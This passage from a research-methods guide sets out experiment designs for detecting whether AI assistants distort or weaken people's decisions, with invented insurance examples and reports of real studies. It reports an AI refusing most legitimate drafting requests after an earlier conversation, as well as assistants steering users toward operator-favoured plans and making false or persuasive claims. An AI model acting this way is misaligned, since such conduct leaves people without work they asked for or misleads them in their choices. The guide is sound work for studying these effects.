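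Its design would still be useful for studying decisions. A researcher could randomly vary the recommendation and the reasons separately, then record what people choose. If the same recommendation persuades many more people with one set of reasons than with another, the reasons contribute to the effect. The researcher would then have to check whether the more persuasive reasons are true and relevant.

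### Testing what people understood

A comprehension test shows whether people know the facts on which their choice depends, but only if it covers those facts. In the finance experiments, Akbulut and colleagues offered people an extra bonus that they could keep or stake on the portfolio they had chosen, and used a three-question quiz to check that they understood the payouts. The stake would double if the portfolio gained more than 5%, halve if it lost more than 5%, and otherwise be returned unchanged.

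Someone could answer all three questions correctly without seeing how the rules apply to her own portfolio. According to the descriptions that American and British participants read, the steady fund might lose about 2% in a bad year and the risky fund 25%. A portfolio with at least 87% in the steady fund would then lose no more than 5%. A person who worked this out could stake her bonus without much fear of losing any of it, while another might stake hers because the chatbot had made her overconfident. Quiz answers can't distinguish these two people, but asking each what would happen to her own stake in a bad year might.

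A total score can also conceal that someone learned much more about one option than the other. Suppose a test has three questions on the strengths of insurance plan A and three on those of plan B. One customer gets two right for each plan. Another gets all three right for A but only one for B, because her assistant barely mentioned B. Both score four out of six, but only the second customer's knowledge is lopsided. The researcher should report the scores for each option separately. The test should also include some false claims the assistant might have made, to check whether customers believe them, since people can know many true facts and still base their choice on a false one.

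People can understand the facts and still be manipulated. A customer may know that a burglary is very unlikely and still buy expensive cover because the assistant spent ten minutes describing one. Poor comprehension doesn't prove manipulation, as people may forget the details of a leaflet once they have used them to decide. The timing of a comprehension test also matters, because a test before the choice can teach people what to think about, and a test afterwards can pick up reasons they found later. One solution is to test a random half before the choice and the other half afterwards, which also shows whether the test itself changed anything.

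### Changing a fact

If people choose for good reasons, their choices should change when the relevant facts do. A researcher can test this by asking participants to choose insurance for a household with either £5,000 or £200 in savings, assigned at random. Plan A, under which the customer pays the first £1,000 of any claim, makes sense for the first household but is risky for the second. The results might look like this:

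| Condition | Choose A with £5,000 saved | Choose A with £200 saved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Balanced assistant | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Assistant favours A | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

The balanced assistant made people pay more attention to the savings, and the one that favoured A made them pay less. That drop in attention is evidence that the assistant favouring A impaired people's reasoning, whereas a rise in choices of A alone would not be. If the shares in the last row had been 90% and 55%, people would still have chosen A too often, but they would have responded more to the savings than people with no assistant did.

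In this design the assistant also knows about the savings, so a large difference may only mean that people followed advice that already took the savings into account. That may be fine for someone who wants to delegate the decision. To test the person's own understanding, the researcher can reveal the savings after the conversation ends. People who know why A was a good idea should reconsider when they learn that the household has only £200, while those who remember only that the assistant recommended A have no reason to.

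This method can mislead. If the same people see the fact change, they may guess that the researcher expects a new answer, so it is better to give different people different versions. The fact also has to be important enough to change the best choice, or a sensible person will ignore it. Even people who respond to the fact may not have weighed it properly. Someone whom the assistant has frightened about floods may buy the most expensive plan in response to a tiny increase in flood risk.

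Changing something that should not matter is equally useful. Cahyono's experiment did this to assistants by varying a preference for short answers, which is no reason to choose a train over a plane. Yang did something similar by varying the conversation before a request. Six models each discussed with a simulated executive whether it had been right to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for something that went against the conclusion they had been reaching, either a letter offering Alex the job back or an announcement that ruled out a return.

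When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 documents. After the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only 4 of 45, whichever way the executive had changed course. Kimi K2.6 wrote 14 of 15 announcements ruling out a return but only 12 of 30 letters offering the job back. Claude's resistance was mainly to the reversal itself, while Kimi's also seemed to depend on whether the decision favored Alex. Testing with only one conversation history would not have shown this difference.

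### Revealing the goal and letting people revise

If an assistant had a hidden goal, the researcher can reveal it after people have chosen and ask whether they want to choose again. This directly tests whether the choice depended on concealment. The researcher also needs a comparison group that gets the same chance to revise without learning the goal, because some people will change their answer whenever someone asks twice. Suppose that, among people who chose plan A, 30% switch after learning that the assistant had instructions to recommend it, and 10% switch in the comparison group. Learning about the goal then accounts for the 20-point difference.

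Some of those 20% may have abandoned a good plan out of anger at the operator, so their switching doesn't show that the assistant manipulated all of them. The researcher can check this if she recorded beforehand which plan suited each person. If revealing the goal makes 40% of the people in the wrong plan switch and hardly anyone in the right one, the disclosure is correcting mistakes. If both groups switch equally often, people are reacting to the operator's secrecy without being able to tell whether the advice was bad for them.

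People who keep their choice are just as hard to interpret. They may have had good reasons all along, or they may be defending a decision they have already made. They may also still believe what the assistant told them and not know what it left out. To test for this last possibility, the researcher can give a random half of each group the best case for the other plan. If this makes many more people switch than learning about the goal does, they lacked information about plan B. If it makes little difference even to people in the wrong plan, they are staying for some other reason.

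Most studies with a hidden goal could add a simple version of this test, because they have to tell participants the truth at the end anyway. Akbulut and colleagues told participants through a video, a written explanation and a quiz after they had given their final answers. One more question after the quiz would have shown how many people stood by those answers. Yang proposes a similar test for substituted letters, where people see the altered decision and must confirm it before sending. If most people confirm it, the substitution may have changed their minds, but if most reject it, they probably sent the first letter without noticing the change.

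### Mediation analysis

Researchers usually use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an assistant's effect on a choice comes through one part of the process, such as a false belief. They estimate how much the assistant changed the belief and multiply that by the estimated strength of the association between the belief and the choice. The product is the indirect effect, and the rest of the total effect is the direct effect.

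Suppose two assistants recommend plan A, and one also falsely claims that the offer ends tonight. With the honest assistant, nobody believes there is a deadline and 60% choose A. With the other, 50% believe there is one and 72% choose A. In that second group, 84% of believers and 60% of non-believers choose A. The indirect effect is 0.5 × (84 − 60) = 12 points, which equals the difference between the assistants, so a researcher concludes that the false deadline explains all of it.

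The conclusion could be completely wrong. Suppose half the customers are trusting and half are sceptical, and the deadline affects nobody's choice, but the second assistant also explains plan A more clearly, which raises choices of A by 12 points in both halves.

| | Trusting | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A with the honest assistant | 80% | 40% |
| Choose A with the other assistant | 92% | 52% |
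| Believe in the deadline | 80% | 20% |

Of every 100 people with the second assistant, 40 trusting and 10 sceptical people believe in the deadline. Their combined rate of choosing A is (40 × 92% + 10 × 52%) / 50 = 84%. For the 10 trusting and 40 sceptical people who don't believe in it, the rate is 60%. These are the figures the researcher saw. Believers choose A more often because most of them are trusting, and trusting people tend to follow recommendations whether or not they believe in the deadline.

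To interpret the 12 points as the effect of the belief, the researcher has to assume that nothing unmeasured influences both the belief and the choice. She cannot confirm this from the data, because the figures would be the same either way. Randomly assigning people to the assistants doesn't help, because it doesn't determine who believes the claim. If she had measured trust before the conversation, she could compare believers with non-believers among equally trusting people, and in this example the difference would disappear. There may always be another trait she did not measure, but she can calculate how strong its influence would have to be to explain the result, which shows how fragile the conclusion is.

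Changing the suspected cause directly is better. The researcher could let the second assistant make its claim and then tell a random half of its customers, before they choose, that the offer does not end tonight. Among those customers, the share choosing A should fall towards 60% if the deadline is responsible, but stay near 72% if the clearer explanation is. The correction may also make people trust the assistant less in general, so a fall would not be conclusive. To check for that, she can tell another random group that an equally false claim, one with no bearing on the choice, is wrong and see whether the share choosing A falls there too.

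## Testing people after the assistance ends

To find out what people keep from the assistant once they stop using it, the researcher takes it away and gives everyone a new decision to make alone. Telling people that a deadline is false doesn't show this, because it only tests whether the deadline affected the choice they were about to make. Scaffolding originally meant support that the teacher later withdraws, so taking the assistant away is also the most direct test of whether it provided scaffolding.

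### What removing the assistant can show

Suppose 80% of people with an assistant choose the better insurance plan for a household, compared with 60% of people without one. A month later, both groups choose a plan for a different household without help. The group that had the assistant will probably score below 80%, because the assistant was supplying part of the answer. The researcher has to compare this group's new score with that of the people who never had the assistant, because the drop alone doesn't show that people have become dependent.

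| Better plan, previously assisted | Better plan, never assisted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 60% | People learned something they can use alone |
| 60% | 60% | The assistant did the work and left people's ability as it was |
| 50% | 60% | People lost an ability, or missed the chance to develop one |

A test before the study begins can distinguish between the two possibilities in the last row. If the assisted group has fallen below its own starting level and the unassisted group hasn't, the assisted people have lost skill. If the assisted group has stayed level while the unassisted group improved, the assisted people missed the practice that the others got on the first household.

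When the decision depends on personal values, there may be no single better plan, so researchers can't always count how many people chose correctly. They can still ask people to explain their choice and answer an objection to it. Someone who understood why plan A suited her can defend it and say what would make it unsuitable, which she couldn't do if she remembered only the recommendation. People also forget good reasons, so researchers should ask the same questions of a group that read a balanced leaflet, for comparison.

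### Planning the retest

The new task should need the same reasoning as the old one but have a different answer. Suppose the assistant recommended insurance plan A, under which the household pays the first £1,000 of a claim, to a household with £5,000 in savings. In the retest, the household has only £200, so A is a bad choice. If 70% of the previously assisted group choose A and only 35% of the unassisted group do, the assisted people have learned the recommendation but not the reason for it.

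Testing people on something the assistant never covered also helps. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), a field experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students, randomly assigned each student to practise one of two mathematics topics, then tested them a week later on practised and unpractised material. A gain on the practised topic alone suggests that students learned that topic, while a gain on both could come from better study habits or more confidence.

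An immediate test measures what people still have in mind, and a later one measures what they retain. Taking the immediate test can help people remember, so researchers who want both results can give it to a random half of each group. They should also not announce the later test, since people may prepare for it.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, show why the unassisted group needs a retest too. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some of the students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later. The unassisted students' average score fell from 56.9% to 50.0%. The AI group's lead shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9, so its score fell by about 10 points. About 7 of those points would probably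 have been lost without AI too, through forgetting or harder questions, and chance could easily explain the other 3. A researcher who had retested only the AI group might have blamed AI for the whole fall.

The retest must really be unassisted. Students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for 17% to 22% of those students' lead. No one broke the rules in the second session, which was also supervised. In a retest at home, people who got used to an assistant in the first round may keep using one.

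Dropout becomes a bigger problem the longer the researcher waits to test people again. Contractor and Reyes paid $5 to students who attended only the first session and $50 to those who attended both, and 97.2% came back. If people do drop out, the researcher can calculate how much their absence could affect the result. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In their second experiment, 18 of the 354 people assigned to such a conversation left before rating their belief again, as did 5 of the 208 who talked to the AI about something unrelated. The conversations lowered belief by about 13 points out of 100 relative to the unrelated chats. When the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, the estimated reduction was 12.5 points.

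In a worse case, people may have left because the AI annoyed them and hardened their views. Participants started at about 80 on average. If all 18 who left the AI group had become completely certain of the conspiracy, and all 5 who left the other group had completely abandoned it, the effect would still be about 9.5 points. Dropout can distort a follow-up much more. In the first of the same researchers' 2024 experiments, about 22% of each group did not complete a follow-up roughly 12 days later. With that many people missing, the same worst case would cancel any effect smaller than about 28 points. Similar dropout rates in the two groups make such a case unlikely, but they don't show that the same kinds of people left each group.

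### Players who lost their adviser

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used the board game Othello to test people after AI assistance ended. Each participant finished three half-played games against a computer. In the first game, 111 people could consult an assistant built on GPT-5.5, which had access to the best next move and would reveal it on request. Another 100 people had no assistant. Everyone played the other two games alone, on boards that called for similar strategies but different opening moves.

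People with the assistant finished the first game with 27.26 discs on average, compared with 21.52 for the others. In the games without it, they averaged only 0.25 more discs than the others (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09). Even the top of that interval is about a fifth of the 5.74-disc advantage they had with help, so most of the benefit disappeared once the assistant was gone. The games were back to back, so the study can't show what happens after a longer break.

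The assisted players' median score in the later games was 28.5, higher than their average with the assistant, but the unassisted players had caught up with them. The later boards were probably easier, or one game was enough practice for both groups. Without the unassisted players' scores, it would have been easy to conclude that the assisted players had learned to play.

Among the 97 assisted players who finished every game, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.307). This correlation could arise without the assistant damaging anyone's skills, and the assisted group as a whole did no worse than the unassisted one. If weak players ask for the best move while strong players prefer to work it out, the weak players will score well with help and badly alone. The conversations fit this explanation, since players who asked for moves more often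 did better in the assisted game and worse in the later ones.

Players who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36). Those who did so in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more discs per game than people who had never had the assistant. Li and colleagues don't claim that thinking aloud caused this, because they did not assign anyone to do it. The skill measures they took before the assistant was introduced don't explain the result, but those measures also barely predicted how well the unassisted group played. A better test would randomly assign some players to propose a move before they see the assistant's.

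Poulidis, Ge and colleagues randomised the type of help in a chess experiment, which they describe in an article on their 2025 paper, *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments as important without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

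Revealing the move improved that move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Alerts improved the immediate move less, but play also improved in the moves that followed. Overall, both kinds of help were better than none. Alerts gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of revealed moves, but less experienced players benefited less from alerts.

Poulidis and colleagues attribute the mistakes after a revealed move to reduced effort and a loss of rhythm. But an excellent move can also lead to a position that the player would never have reached alone and doesn't know how to handle. The longer thinking times fit this explanation at least as well. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) found that its method tended to help weaker chess players, but not stronger ones, when the opponent's king was exposed, possibly because weaker players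 don't know how to finish the attack. To separate the explanations, researchers could have players who had received no help play from the positions that the revealed moves produced. If these players make just as many mistakes, the difficulty of the positions explains the mistakes.

### School experiments with and without guidance

For a student, the unassisted exam may matter more than the assisted homework. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4 with ordinary study among about 1,000 students in Turkish high schools. One version was a plain chatbot, and the other was a tutor that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the solutions. During practice, the chatbot raised students' scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In an exam without AI, students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% lower than those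 who had studied without either version. The tutor largely removed this harm, but its advantage in practice didn't lead to a comparable advantage in the exam.

The closest later experiment to this one took place outside school. Over 12 weeks, more than 200 chess-club students trained on an app that alerted them when a position contained an important opportunity and explained the move afterwards if they missed it. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' page on the experiment, the two randomly assigned groups differed only in that one also had a button that revealed the best move. That group improved by 30%, and the group without the button improved by 64%.

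Students with the button also completed fewer training games, so some of the gap may come from the amount of practice rather than its quality. Both groups had AI help, so the experiment can't show whether training without any AI would have been better or worse than either version. It does show that adding an optional feature to a helpful system can make people learn less.

Other results are more favourable to ordinary chatbots. In Contractor and Reyes's study of one, the AI group kept a small lead after a week, though the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.068). Across 14 other studies, they calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those studies tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weaker evidence about the plain chatbots that most students use.

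How students used the chatbot may explain part of the difference. Contractor and Reyes used the conversation logs to classify 61% of AI users as working with the chatbot, 9% as having it do the work, and most of the rest as doing both. Students who had it do the work submitted better essays in the first session but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. However, only about 70% of the AI group used the chatbot, so that 9% is probably fewer than ten students. They also chose how to use it themselves. The experiments that randomly varied the kind of help are better evidence that asking for answers interferes with learning.

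### Lost skill and distorted choices

Using a tool can be worthwhile even if it makes a person worse at the task without it. Suppose an assistant improves someone's choice of energy tariff by 10 points on some scale whenever she uses it, but relying on it makes her choices 4 points worse when she decides alone. On average she gains if she has the assistant for more than 4/14, or about 29%, of these decisions. The calculation would be different for a doctor whose system might fail in an emergency, because the decisions she makes without it could be the most important ones. It would also be different for a student, who is usually doing the task to learn the skill.

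The effect can also depend on how skilled someone already was. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and others in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A firm that tested only its senior lawyers could miss a problem with how its junior lawyers learn the job.

Testing people after the assistance ends doesn't show whether the assistant distorted a choice. Someone who has forgotten how to compare tariffs may still have the tariff she would want if she understood them all. Another person who can compare insurance plans well may have bought the wrong one because an assistant invented a deadline. She would choose well in a new case with no deadline, so a good result in a withdrawal test doesn't rule out manipulation.

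Customers who have lost the skill to judge advice are less likely to notice if the operator later starts steering them, for example to earn a commission. The researcher can test for this by giving experienced and new users the same unsuitable recommendation, comparing how many in each group accept it, and correcting it before anyone acts on it. If experienced users accept it more often, their reliance has made them more vulnerable, even if every earlier recommendation was good.

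### Lasting correction and lasting manipulation

A person may stick with a choice only because changing it takes effort, as when someone stays in a default pension plan. To learn whether they still prefer it, the researcher has to ask them to choose again from the full list, with no option selected in advance. But a preference or belief that remains after this test may still be based on something false.

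Conspiracy theories are a useful test case because they can often be checked against facts and people believe them strongly. In the 2024 experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and an AI argued against it. Their belief fell substantially, and the reduction lasted for at least two months. Persistence alone doesn't show that the AI helped them, because the effects of deception could also last.

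*Just the Facts* varied the conversations to find out what made them work. The table shows some results from its first experiment, in which belief started at around 80 out of 100.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants were told it was a debate | 11.9 points |
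| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker, so the effect is hard to explain as a trick that depends on people thinking the AI is neutral. However, the groups were too small to rule out that disclosure moderately weakens the effect. The 95% interval for the version with disclosure runs from 6.1 points less effective than the standard version to 2.5 points more effective. Participants rated their beliefs straight after the conversation, so these experiments don't show whether disclosure affects how long the change lasts.

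Selective or made-up evidence can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. When the AI argued for the theory, it effectively persuaded participants to believe it. Participants then learned of any deception, and the AI corrected its false claims in a second conversation.

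That second conversation is part of a good test for telling correction from manipulation. If the first AI made false claims, correcting them removes the basis for the new belief. If its claims were true, there is nothing to correct, and the belief should mostly remain. Revealing the AI's goal is a weaker test, because people may distrust accurate claims from someone who wanted to persuade them.

A further test is to present the opposing case both to people who talked to the AI and to a comparison group who did not. Suppose average belief in a conspiracy theory is 80 among people who never discussed it and 66 among people who discussed it with the AI. The researcher then gives a random half of each group the best case for the theory that uses only accurate facts. If belief among those who receive it rises to 84 in the first group and 70 in the second, the 14-point gap remains. If it rises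 to 84 and 83, the AI's effect mostly disappeared once people heard the opposing case, perhaps because the AI had left out something important. People can also abandon a well-founded view when they hear a clever argument, so the researcher still has to check the facts on both sides.

People's beliefs about other conspiracy theories can show whether they learned to judge evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested debunking conversations soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. One to two months later, after another crisis, the researchers asked participants about other conspiracy theories. Lower belief in these theories would be encouraging, but it could also mean that people had become reluctant to believe in any conspiracy. Adding a few real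 conspiracies, such as Watergate, would show the difference, because people who had learned to weigh evidence should still accept those.

### What regret can show

If people later wish they had chosen differently, the assistant may have led them away from what they wanted, but regret also depends on how things turned out. Suppose 10% of insurance customers have to make a claim in a normal year. Plan A customers must pay the first £1,000 of a claim, so 70% of those who claim regret their choice. So do 10% of those who don't claim, which brings the total to 16% of plan A customers. With the more expensive plan B, 10% regret their choice whether or not they claim.

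Suppose an assistant raises the share of customers choosing plan A from 50% to 90%. In a normal year, regret will be about 15% in the assisted group and 13% in the unassisted group. If a storm makes 40% of customers claim, the figures will be about 32% and 22%. The storm widens the gap from 2 points to 10, although the advice was the same. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the storm hits both groups but hurts people with plan A more, and more of the assisted group has plan A.

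Once people know what happened, they also tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a flooded customer may feel that any honest assistant would have warned her. The researcher can reduce this hindsight bias by recording how likely people thought an insurance claim was when they chose, and by asking about regret once before anything has gone wrong and again later. The researcher can check a reason such as "The assistant told me floods were covered" against the transcript, but "I wish I had paid for the better plan", said after a storm, may only reflect the fact that the storm happened.

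A lack of regret doesn't rule out harmful steering, since people can't regret missing an option they never heard about. Their impressions of how well they did can also be wrong. After the unassisted Othello games, players who had used the assistant rated their success higher than the others did (2.95 compared with 2.51 on a seven-point scale), although they had not done reliably better. One participant lost the assisted game badly, called the assistant unhelpful, and then tied for the best score without it.

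People may also dislike how they are using an assistant but continue anyway. The chess-club students with the button asked for more and more help during the 12 weeks, even though they recognised the risk of relying on it too much. A researcher who treated their growing use as approval would have missed this. Researchers can test for it by offering people a free chance to limit the assistant in advance, for example by disabling the button for the next month, and counting how many accept.

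## A worked study from design to verdict

In this example, the study and its results are invented, but a reader can check the arithmetic with a calculator. An employer offers its staff two health plans. Members of the low-premium plan pay the first $5,000 of their medical bills each year, while the high-premium plan pays almost everything. The insurer earns more on the low-premium plan.

A researcher randomly assigns 3,000 employees to three groups of 1,000. All three groups read the same page of plain facts about the plans. The first group gets only the page, the second also talks to a balanced assistant, and the third also talks to the insurer's assistant, which runs on the same model but has instructions to recommend the low-premium plan to everyone. Any difference between the groups beyond chance therefore comes from the conversations.

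Beforehand, the researcher records everyone's expected medical costs, savings and priorities, and applies a fixed rule to decide which plan suits each person. The low-premium plan suits 600 people in each condition and the high-premium plan suits the other 400. (In a real study, random assignment would make these numbers only roughly equal across conditions.) The main outcome is the share of people who choose the plan that suits them. This is a form of values-congruence, measured against values recorded before the assistant could influence them.

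### How many people the study needs

The researcher first decides what difference would matter. Suppose that the wrong plan costs a person $400 a year on average, and that the employer would replace an assistant that cost its staff $20 a head. That is a change of 5 percentage points in suitable choices. If a pilot suggests that 56% choose suitably with plain facts, the number of people needed in each condition is

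*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 56% to 61%, this gives about 1,520 people per condition. For a fall to 51%, it gives about 1,560.

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 people per condition in their e-book experiments to detect a difference of about 10 points, which is consistent with this formula. The employer can spare only 3,000 staff. With 1,000 per condition, the study can reliably detect differences of about 6 points or more, so the researcher knows from the start that a smaller effect may leave her undecided.

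### What to write down in advance

Researchers usually call this step preregistration, but according to *Consistent and Precise Description of Research Outputs*, people have used the word for different documents written at different times, some of which did not register the study at all. The 2025 version of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, which journals use to set their publication standards, therefore drops the term and distinguishes the registration (a public record that the study exists), the protocol (what the researchers will do) and the analysis plan (how they will analyse the data). The Center for Open Science's *New Preprint Introduces Major Update to the TOP Guidelines* also lists a check by an independent party that the published report matches all three. Psychology does not yet have a settled guideline of its own, but FORRT, a network that promotes open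 research, scheduled a survey on a draft for June to October 2026.

The analysis plan for the health-plan study has to state the rule for suitability, the main outcome, the three comparisons between conditions and the 5-point threshold. It should also name the subgroup that matters most, the people the low-premium plan does not suit, and predict that the insurer's assistant will raise the share of them who choose it. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on trial protocols, cites reviews in which 85% to 100% of the protocols that planned subgroup analyses did not state the expected direction of the effect.

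A registered prediction is also useful when it fails. Salvi and colleagues predicted that chatbots would make people more eager to keep the book they chose, and that people would stand by their choice after learning about the sponsorship. Neither prediction held, and readers know this only because both were on record.

### The results

| People who chose | Plain facts | Balanced assistant | Insurer's assistant |
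|---|---|---|---|
| Low-premium plan, of the 600 it suits | 280 (46.7%) | 440 (73.3%) | 340 (56.7%) |
| Low-premium plan, of the 400 it does not suit | 120 (30.0%) | 110 (27.5%) | 210 (52.5%) |
| Low-premium plan, of all 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 550 (55%) | 550 (55%) |
| The plan that suits them, of all 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 730 (73%) | 530 (53%) |

The last row adds the people who rightly chose the low-premium plan to those who rightly avoided it. With plain facts, the total is 280 + (400 − 120) = 560.

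Both assistants raised the low-premium plan's share from 40% to 55%. With the balanced assistant, suitable choices rose by 17 points, but with the insurer's they fell by 3. To see how far chance could explain such differences, the researcher calculates a 95% interval for each:

(*p₂* − *p₁*) ± 1.96 × √[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n₂*]

For the 3-point fall, the square root is 0.0223, so the interval is −3 ± 4.4 points.

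| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low-premium share, either assistant against plain facts | +15.0 | 10.7 to 19.3 |
| Suitable choices, balanced assistant against plain facts | +17.0 | 12.9 to 21.1 |
| Suitable choices, insurer's assistant against plain facts | −3.0 | −7.4 to 1.4 |
| Suitable choices, insurer's assistant against balanced | −20.0 | −24.1 to −15.9 |
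| Low-premium share where it suits, insurer's against plain facts | +10.0 | 4.4 to 15.6 |
| Low-premium share where it does not suit, insurer's against plain facts | +22.5 | 15.9 to 29.1 |

These are intervals for the differences. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guidance on reporting trials, says researchers often mistakenly give a separate interval for each group, which leaves readers to guess how uncertain the difference is.

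### Undecided is different from no effect

The insurer could truthfully report that its assistant "had no significant effect on the quality of decisions", but this would be misleading because the interval includes a fall of 7 points, which is more than the employer would accept.

To claim that an effect is too small to matter, the insurer would need an equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, which consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a fall of 5 points or more, and the other checks for a rise of the same size. If the data rule out both, the effect is practically equivalent to zero. Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 gives the same result.

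For the insurer's assistant, the 90% interval runs from −6.7 to 0.7 points. The data rule out a 5-point improvement (p = 0.0002) but not a 5-point fall (p = 0.18), so the overall effect is undecided. However, the insurer can no longer claim a worthwhile benefit over plain facts. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends giving the interval, pointing out that it includes values of practical importance, and calling the data inconclusive.

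The threshold can decide the result, so the researcher has to justify it before seeing the data. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of experiments that included AI advice to jurors, tested two non-significant effects against a threshold of 0.20 standard deviations. One effect was clearly small enough to pass. The other narrowly failed (p = 0.051) but would have passed with a threshold of 0.25. An analyst free to choose the threshold afterwards could have reported the second result as evidence of no effect. Tomek and colleagues accept that thresholds are partly subjective and ask researchers to state their reasons so that others can dispute them.

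A result can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which two groups differ by 0.32 on a mood scale and the researchers regard anything under 0.5 as negligible. The result is inconclusive with 15 people per group, but with 200 per group and the same averages, the gap is significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than 0.5. The health-plan study would have produced the same kind of result with 10,000 people per condition and the same percentages. Its 95% interval would run from −4.4 to −1.6, which indicates a real fall, but one smaller than the employer's threshold. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a three-sided version of the equivalence test, which can also show that an effect is larger than the threshold. The balanced assistant's effect would pass that test easily,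 since its whole interval lies above 5 points.

Salvi and colleagues seem to have treated a non-significant result as equivalence. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the condition, and no two conditions differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people persuaded by a chatbot stood behind their choices as much as anyone else. But with about 400 people per condition, the 90% interval for a difference extends about 5.5 points either side of the estimate, so even identical percentages would not have established equivalence within 5 points.

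Passing an equivalence test doesn't show that two assistants are equally good. In the health-plan study, 55% of people chose the low-premium plan with each assistant, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to 3.7 points. The assistants' effects on plan shares are therefore equivalent, but their rates of suitable choices differ by 20 points.

### The two effects behind the 3-point fall

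With the insurer's assistant rather than plain facts, 60 more of the people suited to the low-premium plan chose it, but so did 90 more of the people not suited to it. The first increase raised the share of suitable choices by 6 percentage points, and the second lowered it by 9.

Counting people this way treats both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a chronically ill employee who picks the low-premium plan loses $1,500 a year, while a healthy one who picks the high-premium plan loses $500. The insurer's assistant then costs the staff an average of $105 each (95% interval $62 to $148), and the overall verdict is no longer undecided. If the two costs are reversed, it saves them an average of $45 each (95% interval from a $7 loss to a $97 gain). Weighing mistakes by cost is often sensible, but researchers should fix the costs in the analysis plan, because afterwards they could choose costs that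 gave the answer they wanted.

The balanced assistant raised the share choosing the low-premium plan by 26.7 points among people the plan suits and hardly changed it among the rest (−2.5 points). The insurer's assistant raised the share in both groups, and by more among people the plan does not suit. With plain facts, people the plan suits were 16.7 points more likely to choose it than the rest. With the insurer's assistant, that gap was only 4.2 points, which could be due to chance.

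To claim that the insurer's assistant had a larger effect on one group than on the other, the researcher has to compare the two effects directly, with an interaction test. The difference is 22.5 − 10.0 = 12.5 points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 21.2 (p = 0.0049). Researchers often skip this test and point out that an effect is significant in one group and not in the other. That proves very little, since the effect may miss significance in one group only because that group is smaller. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of surgical trials in which only 6% of 54 subgroup analyses used an interaction test.

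Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, provide questions for judging such claims in medical trials. They ask whether the researchers predicted the direction, whether earlier evidence supports it, whether chance is an unlikely explanation, how many subgroups the researchers tried, and whether they avoided arbitrary cut-off points. They treat a result with a p-value above 0.05 as very likely due to chance and one with a p-value of 0.005 or less as unlikely to be, though they admit these bands are arbitrary. The health-plan result falls just inside the best band. It does less well on cut-offs, because the suitability rule divides people into two groups even when the plans would cost them almost the same. The researcher could also report how the effect varies with the size of the cost difference.

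Schandelmaier and colleagues apply their questions only to characteristics measured before or at random assignment, or to fixed traits such as age. In their example, a trial of strict insulin treatment in intensive care, the treatment appeared to raise mortality among patients who stayed less than three days and lower it among those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two trial groups were not comparable.

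Recording priorities after the conversation would create the same problem. The insurer's assistant led 210 people to the wrong plan. If it also persuaded 60 of them that a low monthly bill matters most, their choices would be counted as suitable. Suitable choices would rise from 530 to 590, and the assistant would appear to do 3 points better than plain facts instead of 3 points worse.

### If the subgroup was not specified in advance

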